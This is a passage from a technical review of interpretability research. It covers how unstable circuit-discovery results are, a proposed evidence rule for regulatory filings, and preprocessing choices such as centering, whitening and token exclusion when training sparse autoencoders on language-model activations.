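$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The published counts are enough to check the flip rate. The most common claim has 3,107 specifications, which give $3{,}107 \times 3{,}106$ matching pairs, counting each pair in both orders. All nine claims together give 15,341,442 matching pairs out of 57,161,160 possible pairs, so the flip rate is $1 - 0.268 = 0.732$, or 73.2 percent. If the nine claims were equally common, it would be 88.9 percent.

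The circuits themselves also differ. The model's graph has 32,491 edges, and the median overlap between two circuits (the edges they share, divided by all the edges in either) was 4 percent. The evaluation metric was the most influential single choice, but holding it constant still left a flip rate of 59.4 percent. Holding any one of the other choices constant left the rate above 70 percent.

### How much is due to circuit size

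The circuits ranged from 10 edges (33 percent of specifications) to 10,000 (27 percent), and these were the two most common sizes. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges led to the same claim. Judging by the published counts, that claim was almost certainly "early layers, distributed", in which case these large circuits account for 87 percent of the specifications that led to it. Much of the contradiction between "early" and "late" therefore comes from comparing very large circuits with small ones.

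Differences in circuit size also limit the overlap. A 10-edge circuit entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit overlaps with it by only 0.1 percent. About 18 percent of all pairs combine these two sizes, so the low median is not purely a sign that the analyses found unrelated mechanisms.

Mahale addressed this by comparing only circuits with the same number of edges and removing size from the claim. The location alone still differed in 27.1 percent of pairs (95% confidence interval 25.5 to 28.6), almost the same as the 27.5 percent with size left in the claim.

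The 27 percent average combines very different rates for small and large circuits. About 89 percent of the same-size pairs consist of two 10-edge circuits or two 10,000-edge circuits. Claims differed in 45 percent of the 10-edge pairs and in none of the 10,000-edge pairs. At every size from 10 to 2,000 edges, claims differed in between 34 and 58 percent of pairs. Researchers usually want circuits small enough to understand, so this range is more relevant to them than the average.

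Across all sizes, random circuits had a lower flip rate than the discovered ones, at 67.7 percent. However, random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every component in the model, so they always lead to the same claim. At equal size, the random circuits had a flip rate of 42.3 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for the discovered ones. The discovery methods therefore find real structure in the model, though they often disagree about where it is.

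The discarded specifications are another reason for caution. Comprehensiveness, the metric that measures how much removing the circuit harms performance, lost almost none of its specifications to the threshold, while the other three metrics lost between 63 and 78 percent of theirs. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52 percent of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25, and a more even mix could have a different flip rate. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m but had not done so when the paper came out in August 2026.

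The appropriate flip rate depends on what the analysts are free to choose. Two analysts who may use any of these settings will often get circuits of very different sizes, and the 73.2 percent flip rate describes their disagreement. They will disagree much less if they agree on a circuit size first.

### A rule for regulatory filings

Mahale designed the claims with the EU AI Act in mind. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Mahale therefore wrote one set of claims for the people who oversee a system and another for the people it affects. The results above use the first set.

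The paper proposes that a provider should be able to file a claim only if enough defensible analyses support it. If $\pi^*$ is the share of specifications that lead to the most common claim, the claim is "filable" at tolerance $\alpha$ when

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

At the study's loosest tolerance, 20 percent, the most common claim would need a share of 80 percent, but it had 41.1 percent. Even the vaguest claim for affected people, with only two possible versions, reached 72.9 percent.

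This rule is a proposal, not part of the Act. Its main advantage is that regulators would not have to decide which ablation method or metric is correct. But the result depends on which specifications the provider declares. A provider who declared only settings that produce 10,000-edge circuits would reach 100 percent agreement in this study, without any evidence that those circuits explain the model better. Mahale would require a citation for every option and a report of how many specifications failed, which would make this kind of selection easier to notice but would not prevent it.

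### Different circuits, possibly one mechanism

Disagreement between circuits would be less worrying if they were interchangeable parts of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence that they are in the Pythia models. They had the models copy a word from earlier in a sequence, using words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a mixed control set. With one discovery method, they extracted three circuits per condition in each of five models, 75 in total.

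In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5 percent on average, and two from different bands by 36.6 percent. Yet a circuit extracted from one sample of words was about as accurate on another sample from the same band as on its own. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own band. If those edges had computed something specific to rare words, for example, they should have helped much less with common ones.

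To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers that either copied a word from the prompt or recalled one from memory, depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for copying and recall. In those six, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Mahale's reply is that the name-completion circuits do not behave alike. Two circuits agreed on 60.3 percent of prompts about whether they gave the right answer. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

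$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.603, and the reported kappa of 0.015 implies that chance alone would give 0.597. Knowing which prompts one circuit got right therefore gives almost no information about which prompts another got right.

This shows that the circuits are not interchangeable, but many of them may not explain the behaviour. Accuracy ranged from 51 percent at some sizes to 95 percent at others. If an answer counts as correct when the circuit ranks the right name above the repeated one, 51 percent is no better than chance, and two circuits at chance would have a kappa near zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits that nearly all kept at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy, and they varied the input words instead of the analysis settings. Both findings can be right, because repeated runs of one method may find versions of the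 same mechanism, while a wide range of settings also produces circuits that do not work.

However, two circuits can differ substantially even when they reproduce the model equally well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for the "years" circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with several settings. One combination found 28 edges and another found 10. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 20 percent of prompts, but their reported overlap of 8.6 percent means that they had only three edges in common. (The same paper reports overlaps as low as 7 percent for name completion, but those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so they are weak evidence about working circuits.)

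Some of this instability comes from the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of ablating an edge typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. The fast approximations that most discovery methods rely on varied even more, often by more than their average size. When researchers redrew the dataset 100 times from the same prompts and repeated the discovery, the circuits overlapped by 56 percent on average across three models and three tasks.

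More prompts would reduce this kind of instability, but they would not help if several circuits explain the behaviour perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR without error. On average, each could be interpreted as a sequence of logic gates in 536 ways. Larger networks generally had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer.

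These were toy networks, and nobody can run the same exhaustive check on a language model. But the XOR result shows that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly without being the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model. A perfect score does not establish that the model computes its answer in one particular way, though, because it cannot rule out the other 84 circuits.

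## Centering activations before training a sparse autoencoder

Attention heads and MLPs can be hard to interpret because even a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break activations into features that ideally have one meaning each. Before training, they have to decide whether to subtract the mean activation. Subtracting it makes little difference on some models, but on others an SAE trained without this step wastes most of its dictionary.

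### The SAE equations and dead features

For an activation $x$ with $d$ dimensions and a dictionary of $n$ features, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$, the feature strengths $z$ and the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b.$$

The SAE subtracts the vector $b$ from each activation before encoding it and adds $b$ back after decoding, so if $b$ equals the mean activation, the encoder works on centered activations. ReLU takes the encoder's pre-activations as input and replaces the negative ones with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.

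SAEs differ mainly in how they keep $z$ sparse. The original ReLU version adds the penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ to the reconstruction error. The TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, has no penalty. It keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)).$$

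A feature that never activates is called dead. Its encoder weights receive no gradient, so training cannot improve them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features died when they did nothing to prevent it.

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) investigated why SAE features die. They trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on models of text, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72 percent were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. Even within ESM3, a protein language model, the rate ranged from under 20 to over 80 percent depending on the layer.

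### How a large mean leaves features dead

Suppose one dimension of the activations is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a feature's weight on that dimension is 0.01, the dimension adds 10 to the feature's pre-activation on every token, so the feature always activates; if the weight is −0.01, it subtracts 10, and the feature never activates. The sign is random because the weights are initialized randomly.

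More generally, let $w_i$ be the encoder weights of feature $i$ and $\mu$ the mean activation. If the biases start at zero, the pre-activation has two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The part $w_i \cdot \mu$ is the same for every token, and only $w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$ depends on the text. Simon and colleagues compare the typical sizes of these parts with the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

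where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations, one for each dimension. They then derive the share of features that are dead before training begins:

1. Each $w_i$ starts as a random vector of length 1. Across features, the constant part is therefore roughly normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$.
2. For any one feature, the varying part is roughly normal across tokens, with standard deviation $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$.
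3. Among $N$ tokens, the largest varying part is about $C$ standard deviations above zero, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $N = 100{,}000$, $C \approx 4.26$.
4. A feature is dead if even this largest value cannot lift it above zero, which happens when $w_i \cdot \mu < -C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$.
5. Dividing both sides by $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$ gives

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

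The formula gives 0.001 percent for $\gamma = 1$, 20 percent for $\gamma = 5$, and 39 percent for $\gamma = 15$. The result never exceeds 50 percent because about half of the features have a positive constant part.

In a TopK SAE, a feature must also have one of the $k$ largest pre-activations to be active on a token. When $\gamma$ is high, nearly all of the top $k$ on every token are the features with the largest constant parts. The probability that a feature is never in the top $k$ is then about $\Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$, where $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$. For $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$ features, this probability is 94 percent at $\gamma = 5$ and 98 percent at $\gamma = 15$.

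The share of features counted as dead also depends on the number of tokens tested, because more tokens give a feature more chances to activate. For $\gamma = 5$, the ReLU formula gives a dead share of 27 percent with 1,000 tokens and 17 percent with a million. Simon and colleagues tested on 100,000 examples, whereas Gao and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not activate for 10 million tokens, so their rates are not directly comparable.

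### Evidence from 454 layers

Simon and colleagues measured $\gamma$ and the initial death rate for 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 when dead features were defined as those that were never positive, and 0.89 when they were defined as those that never ranked in the top $k$. On some layers the ReLU formula predicted too many deaths, because extreme activations occasionally made supposedly dead features positive.

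Centering the activations is a more direct test of the explanation. It reduced the share of dead features at initialization from 83 percent to near zero on ESM3 and from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold3. Centering changed little on GPT-2 and Pythia, as expected if the explanation is correct, because both have a low $\gamma$.

The correlation between $\gamma$ and the death rate depends on a preprocessing choice. The researchers trained the SAEs on the original activations, but rescaled every token's activation vector to the same length before computing $\gamma$. At initialization, the vector's length does not affect which of the token's pre-activations are largest, but a few very long vectors can inflate $\sigma$ and make $\gamma$ look small. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model, rescaling raised $\gamma$ by a median factor of 5.3. Without it, the correlation across that model's layers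 was −0.61, which would suggest that a larger offset protects features from dying. Someone trying to replicate the finding on this model without knowing about the rescaling would get the opposite result.

### Mean or geometric median

Simon and colleagues call their method mean-centering, but by default they subtract the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. On 15 of their 19 models, the geometric median is close to the mean. On the other four, a few tokens with extreme activations pull the mean away from the typical token's activation. The table shows the percentage of dead features at initialization in the layer of each model where the two centers differed most.

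| Model | No centering | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6 | 59.0 | 2.3 |
| ModernBERT | 55.1 | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5 | 88.3 | 0.0 |

On three of the four models, subtracting the ordinary mean was worse than not centering at all. As in the LLaMA2 example, tokens with massive activations distort this mean, so subtracting it gives the ordinary tokens a new offset. (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that such tokens can also make an SAE's scores misleading.) A methods section that mentions only "mean-centering" could therefore lead readers to subtract the ordinary mean and get worse results.

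### Why longer training is not a substitute

Because training adjusts $b$, an SAE could in principle learn the mean by itself. Simon and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations. For $\gamma$ up to 5, $b$ reached about 99 percent of the mean within 200,000 steps. For $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it reached only 50 to 70 percent after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90 percent of the features were still dead.

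The features that do activate slow $b$'s movement towards the mean. The gradient for an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, so a large offset produces a large gradient, while the gradient for a bias has no such factor. Active features therefore learn to reconstruct the mean before $b$ does, which leaves little error to push $b$ towards it. When the researchers froze all the weights at $\gamma = 20$, $b$ reached 99 percent of the mean in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87 percent after a million steps of normal training.

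Recovery also depends on the absolute size of the mean. AlphaFold3 and an early layer of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and both started with 98 percent of features dead, but AlphaFold3's mean is 160 times larger. After the same amount of training, the rate was still 98 percent on AlphaFold3 and had fallen to 83 percent on ESM3. (The 72 percent for AlphaFold3 quoted earlier probably comes from a longer run with the best of several learning rates.)

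To reduce dead features, Gao and colleagues add a second loss, AuxK, which trains them to reconstruct what the active features miss. In the version Simon and colleagues analysed, this loss applies ReLU first, so a feature whose pre-activations are all negative still gets no gradient. AuxK mainly helps features whose pre-activations are positive but never rank in the top $k$, by keeping them from turning negative later. In a middle layer of ESM3, about 75 percent of features were dead at the end of ordinary training, about 25 percent with AuxK, and almost none with centering.

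The sparsity penalty can also kill features. An early post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread attributed dead features to the penalty killing them before they find a useful direction. In a centered ReLU SAE that started with no dead features, the strongest penalty Simon and colleagues tried left about 80 percent dead.

### Effects on what the SAE finds

Dead features would be a minor problem if the remaining features captured the same information. Simon and colleagues checked this in ESM3 by counting how many of 187 biological concepts from a protein database had at least one feature that detected them accurately.

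| Dictionary size | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Centering activations before training the smallest dictionary added 39 concepts, while making the dictionary four times larger added only 12. Without centering, researchers could easily underestimate how much biology this layer represents. The exact counts depend on which concepts were included, and the researchers included only those that features in a related model had already detected at least moderately well.

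Rescaling each token instead of centering lowered the death rate in this layer to about 20 percent, but the SAE found fewer concepts than with no preprocessing, so a low death rate does not guarantee a better dictionary.

The evidence that centering matters is weaker for language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model in their main comparison, and they did not count concepts in any of these models. The largest Pythia model they used has 410 million parameters, so larger language models could behave differently.

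### How SAE papers have handled centering

Bricken and colleagues subtracted $b$ from the input and initialized $b$ to the geometric median, which centers the activations from the first training step. They added the subtraction because their SAEs had failed on toy problems without it. They say they provide no rigorous ablations for their design choices.

Six months later, the same team dropped the centering step. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) give the encoder as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, with the encoder and decoder biases both starting at zero, and do not explain the change. Fewer than 1 percent of features were dead at the end of training, so the omission apparently did no harm on the models the team used. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) still leave out the subtraction but use data to choose each feature's starting $b_{\text{enc}}$ so that the feature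 activates at a set rate. The team considered this important for avoiding dead features but had not tested its choices extensively.

The encoder equation alone does not tell readers whether training started from centered activations, because

$$W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}x + (b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}b).$$

An encoder that doesn't subtract $b$ can therefore compute exactly the same features if $b_{\text{enc}}$ has the right values, so readers also need to know the starting values. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They subtracted $b$ during training but started it at zero, so the activations were not centered at first. After training, they merged $b$ into the encoder bias. They explain all this in the paper, but readers could not reconstruct it from the released weights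 alone.

The word "mean" can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues subtract "the mean over the $d_{\text{model}}$ dimension" and scale every activation to length 1. As in LayerNorm, this mean is taken over the entries of a single activation, so subtracting it does not center the activations across the dataset. Their encoder also has a parameter $b$ that can center them. Simon and colleagues list the paper among those that use centering, and note that it does not test centering separately.

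Later papers are no more consistent about centering. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the mean of the training activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the mean and standard deviation of an initial batch and merges them into the weights after training. The encoder in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) has no subtraction. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes its SAE as similar to that of Bricken and colleagues, but its equations contain neither the subtraction nor a decoder bias, so the features have to reconstruct the mean. It also penalizes large encoder biases, which could otherwise cancel the constant part of the pre-activations. The papers' code may include steps missing from their equations.

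### PCA whitening

Centering removes the offset but leaves large differences in variance between directions. In Evo1, a genomic model, 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99 percent of the variance, and features aligned with them rank highest on every token. Simon and colleagues found that 96 percent of features were dead at initialization on raw activations and 73 percent after centering. Standardizing each dimension as well lowered the rate to 49 percent, and whitening lowered it to zero. Standardization did not eliminate dead features because it leaves the correlations between dimensions in place.

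Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) tested whitening on language models in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. They subtract the mean, compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and split it into eigenvectors $E$ and a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues $D$, so that $\Sigma = EDE^\top$. The SAE then receives

$$\tilde{x} = D^{-1/2}E^\top(x - \mu).$$

Multiplying the SAE's output by $ED^{1/2}$ and adding the mean reverses the transformation. The researchers add a small constant to the eigenvalues to avoid dividing by numbers near zero but do not report its value, which determines how strongly whitening amplifies the weakest directions.

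One study compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with and without whitening on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Its listed settings give 12 pairs of ReLU SAEs and 8 pairs of TopK SAEs. The scores come from SAEBench, a standard set of tests.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
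| Detecting a property with one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Removing one concept without affecting others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening made single features better detectors in both kinds of SAE. It also improved both removal scores for ReLU SAEs, but its effects on those scores for TopK SAEs were not statistically significant. The largest reported gain, 372 percent, is a rise from 0.021 to 0.098, which is still below the TopK score without whitening. The choice also affects comparisons between SAE types, because whitening reduces TopK's lead in removing spurious correlations from 0.135 to 0.033.

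For ReLU SAEs, the gap between the prediction score and a perfect 1 more than doubled, from 0.020 to 0.046. For TopK SAEs, it more than tripled. The researchers call this loss in reconstruction modest. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the SAE is used to detect concepts or to replace the activations in a running model.

The experiment does not separate the effect of whitening from that of centering, because whitening includes subtracting the mean, while the baseline encoder, as written, subtracts nothing. Centering probably contributed little on Pythia, given the low $\gamma$ that Simon and colleagues measured in other Pythia models, but they did not test Gemma.

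The loss used to train the whitened SAEs is also unclear. Simon and colleagues warn that whitening changes the loss, because errors in directions that were minor before whitening then count as much as errors in major ones. Sarawatula and Klindt write that they reverse the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss, which would preserve the original weighting. But they also suggest that reconstruction got worse because whitening gives all directions equal importance, including noisy ones. That explanation better fits a loss computed on the whitened activations. The two losses would favor different features, but an SAE trained with either could be described as "trained on PCA-whitened activations".

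## Dropped tokens and outlier activations in sparse autoencoders and lenses

Centering does not remove massive activations, and Delisle and Tan found that these distort two common measures of an SAE's quality. One is variance explained, or how well the SAE rebuilds the activations. The other is ablation damage, or how much the model's predictions worsen when researchers set one feature to zero. Both can change drastically when researchers leave out a few tokens, sometimes only the first one in each text.

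### One direction with most of the variance

A few extreme tokens can account for nearly all the variance in a set of activations. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 100 along some direction, and the other 99 have a value of 0. The variance along that direction is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 100^2 = 99$. If the variance in all other directions adds up to 1, this direction accounts for 99 percent of the total.

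Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of ten language models, the first principal component (the direction with the most variance) held 70 to 99.9 percent of the activation variance, even after they subtracted the mean. In Pythia-160M, its share jumped from 21 percent after layer 1 to 93 percent after layer 3, which fits the sudden appearance of massive activations in early layers. In untrained copies of the model, its share never exceeded about 5 percent.

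### How a high score hides a large error

Researchers usually report an SAE's error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the total splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. That leaves

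$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction's share of the variance, $w$, is 0.99888, and the SAEs miss 33 percent of the variance in all other directions. They therefore miss about $0.00112 \times 0.33 = 0.00037$ of the total variance and explain 99.96 percent of it. The fraction missed outside the dominant direction is about 890 times the fraction missed overall.

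The headline figure can also rank SAEs in the wrong order:

| Model | Dominant direction's share | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, all other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAEs have the lowest total error in the table but the highest error outside the dominant direction. The Gemma SAEs have the highest total error.

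The dominant direction is a real part of the activations, and the model's predictions depend on it, so an SAE arguably deserves credit for reconstructing it. When Delisle and Tan fixed the activations' values along this direction at their average, Qwen's prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4. But the direction carries little information about the text. On four text classification tasks, probes reached 79 to 86 percent accuracy with the full activations and 38 to 40 percent with only the dominant direction. Removing that direction changed the accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The error in the other directions therefore matters most for studying what a model represents about a text.

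### Many ways to rebuild one direction

A TopK SAE limits how many features are active on a token but not how strong they are, so it can rebuild the dominant direction in many equally good ways. Take the activation $(60, 0, 0)$. A single feature pointing along $(1, 0, 0)$ with strength 60 rebuilds it exactly. So do two features that point only partly in that direction:

$$50\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 50\,(0.6,\ -0.8,\ 0) = (60,\ 0,\ 0).$$

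Another training run might instead learn $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$. The cosine similarity between a feature from one pair and a feature from the other is 0.36, so someone comparing the two runs would count them as different features. Delisle and Tan proved that, for a single isolated direction, infinitely many TopK SAEs have zero error.

The same pattern appeared in real SAEs. Each one had between 38 and 106 features that were partly aligned with the dominant direction and almost never recurred in another run. On GPT-2's extreme tokens, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with that direction.

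The arithmetic also explains why these features look important. Deleting the first feature of the pair changes the SAE's output to $(30, -40, 0)$. Half of the dominant value is missing, and the second feature's −40, which the first feature had cancelled, is now an error in a direction where the original activation was zero. In nine models, Delisle and Tan deleted only the part of each top-ranked feature that lies outside the dominant direction, which caused 71 to 107 percent as much damage as deleting the whole feature. Much of the measured importance therefore seems to come from losing this cancellation.

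A penalty on feature strength discourages such pairs because the pair above needs a total strength of 100, while the aligned feature needs 60. On GPT-2, adding this penalty to TopK training raised the share of top-ranked features that recurred in another run from 6 percent to 95 percent. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent.

### The most important features recur least

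Delisle and Tan ranked features by importance, measured as the increase in the model's prediction loss when a feature was set to zero in the SAE's output. They counted a feature as recurring if an SAE trained from a different random start had a feature with a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models were similar. In the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction is weakest, 87 and 92 percent of the top 50 recurred.

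The finding applies only to the very top of the ranking. Across the whole dictionary, more important features were slightly more likely to recur. But researchers often choose which features to study from the top of such a ranking.

How many of the top-ranked features recur also depends on two preprocessing choices in the ranking. When Delisle and Tan left the first position of each text out of the loss, the share of GPT-2's top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5 to 70 percent with the same SAEs. They also tried replacing an active feature's strength with one it had on another token, rather than setting it to zero. The share was then 83 percent in GPT-2 but only 27.5 percent in Pythia-1.4B.

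### Removing the direction before or after training

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to take the dominant direction out of the SAE's input. If $v$ is that direction and $x$ a centered activation, they train the SAE on

$$x - (v^\top x)\,v$$

and add the removed part back to its output, so the language model still receives it. In the models with the problem, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from between 4 and 39.5 percent to between 73 and 99.5 percent. The error in the other directions fell by 34 percent in Qwen and by 1 to 5 percent elsewhere.

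This comparison slightly favors the new method because it stores one extra number per token. When the method used one fewer feature to offset this advantage, it kept 99 percent of its improvement in Qwen and 68 to 80 percent in three other models.

For an existing SAE, a remedy that takes less compute is to drop the partly aligned features from the ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded any feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction was 0.01 or more, which removed at most 4 percent of the features in any model. Between 77.5 and 96 percent of the new top 50 recurred. This method leaves the SAE unchanged, so it does not reduce reconstruction error.

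The choice of ranking affected how well the features could be used to change a model's output. In one test, Delisle and Tan picked five features from the top 50 and copied their values from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or vice versa, to make the model switch between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they excluded the aligned features, it worked 9, 32 and 4 percent of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 65 percent with either ranking.

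Other measures barely improved. Classifiers that used 20 SAE features were about as accurate with or without the dominant direction in the training data. Automatically written descriptions of the top features became more accurate in five models but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

### Whitening and norm filtering

Researchers can also whiten the activations, or discard those with unusually large norms before training (norm filtering). Delisle and Tan compared these methods using a cutoff of ten times the median norm. The table shows the fraction of variance outside the dominant direction that each SAE left unexplained, first on all tokens and then only on tokens below the cutoff. Always predicting the mean would give a value of 1.

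| Training data | GPT-2, all | GPT-2, below cutoff | Qwen, all | Qwen, below cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered only | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.323 | 0.278 |
| Dominant direction removed | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.202 | 0.236 |
| Whitened | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.196 | 0.228 |
| Long activations discarded | 76.9 | 0.134 | 253 | 0.343 |

The norm-filtered SAE for GPT-2 works well on the kind of tokens it saw in training but fails completely on the rest. Inserting it into the model at every position gave a loss of 5.3, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary SAE. Anyone using a norm-filtered SAE therefore needs to know which tokens to skip.

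Whitening did about as well as removing the dominant direction, but in Qwen it raised the total error to 2.4 times the ordinary SAE's. Judged by the usual score, the whitened SAE would seem worse, even though it was much better at reconstructing the rest of the activation. This might explain some of the loss in reconstruction quality that Saraswatula and Klindt reported for whitening. However, in Gemma-2-2B, one of the models Saraswatula and Klindt used, Delisle and Tan found no gain in the other directions either.

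### What dropping the first token removes

Leaving out the first token is a common way to avoid massive activations. Delisle and Tan tested how well it works by recomputing the dominant direction's share of the variance after different exclusions:

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
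| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

The same exclusion solves the problem in GPT-2 but does almost nothing in Qwen. In Llama, it works only if the tokenizer has added its special start token to the beginning of the text. Without the start token, some later tokens evidently have extreme activations as well. Many tokenizers add it by default, so researchers may not think to report it.

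Even "first position" can be ambiguous. Delisle and Tan define it as position zero in the token array. If a tokenizer pads short texts on the left, that position often contains padding instead of the start token. This could be why excluding it had so little effect in Gemma, where removing special tokens by name worked much better.

Text length matters too, because first tokens make up a larger share of the data when texts are shorter. Delisle and Tan scored a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on text cut into pieces of different lengths. The SAE left 2.4 percent of the total variance unexplained with 128-token pieces and 11.9 percent with 2,049-token pieces, but its error outside the dominant direction fell slightly, from 19.4 to 17.8 percent. Most of their experiments use texts of at most 128 tokens, so the distortion they report is probably larger than it would be with longer texts.

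### Exclusions in released dictionaries

Most researchers download SAEs instead of training them, so they depend on what the developers disclose. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues state that they excluded start, end and padding tokens both when collecting activations and when computing scores, and that they divided all activations by one constant. When Delisle and Tan applied the same exclusions, the error outside the dominant direction was usually 2 to 6 percent higher than the total error. The largest gap was 56 percent, in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B.

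The developers of *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, disclose less about their exclusions. They filtered out activations with "extremely large" lengths, and they add that these occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. They do not give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on SAEs for Qwen3-8B:

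| Layer | Cutoff | Tokens removed | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, all other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | 0% | 1.02 | 178 |
| 7 | 5, 10 or 20 times | 0.8% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
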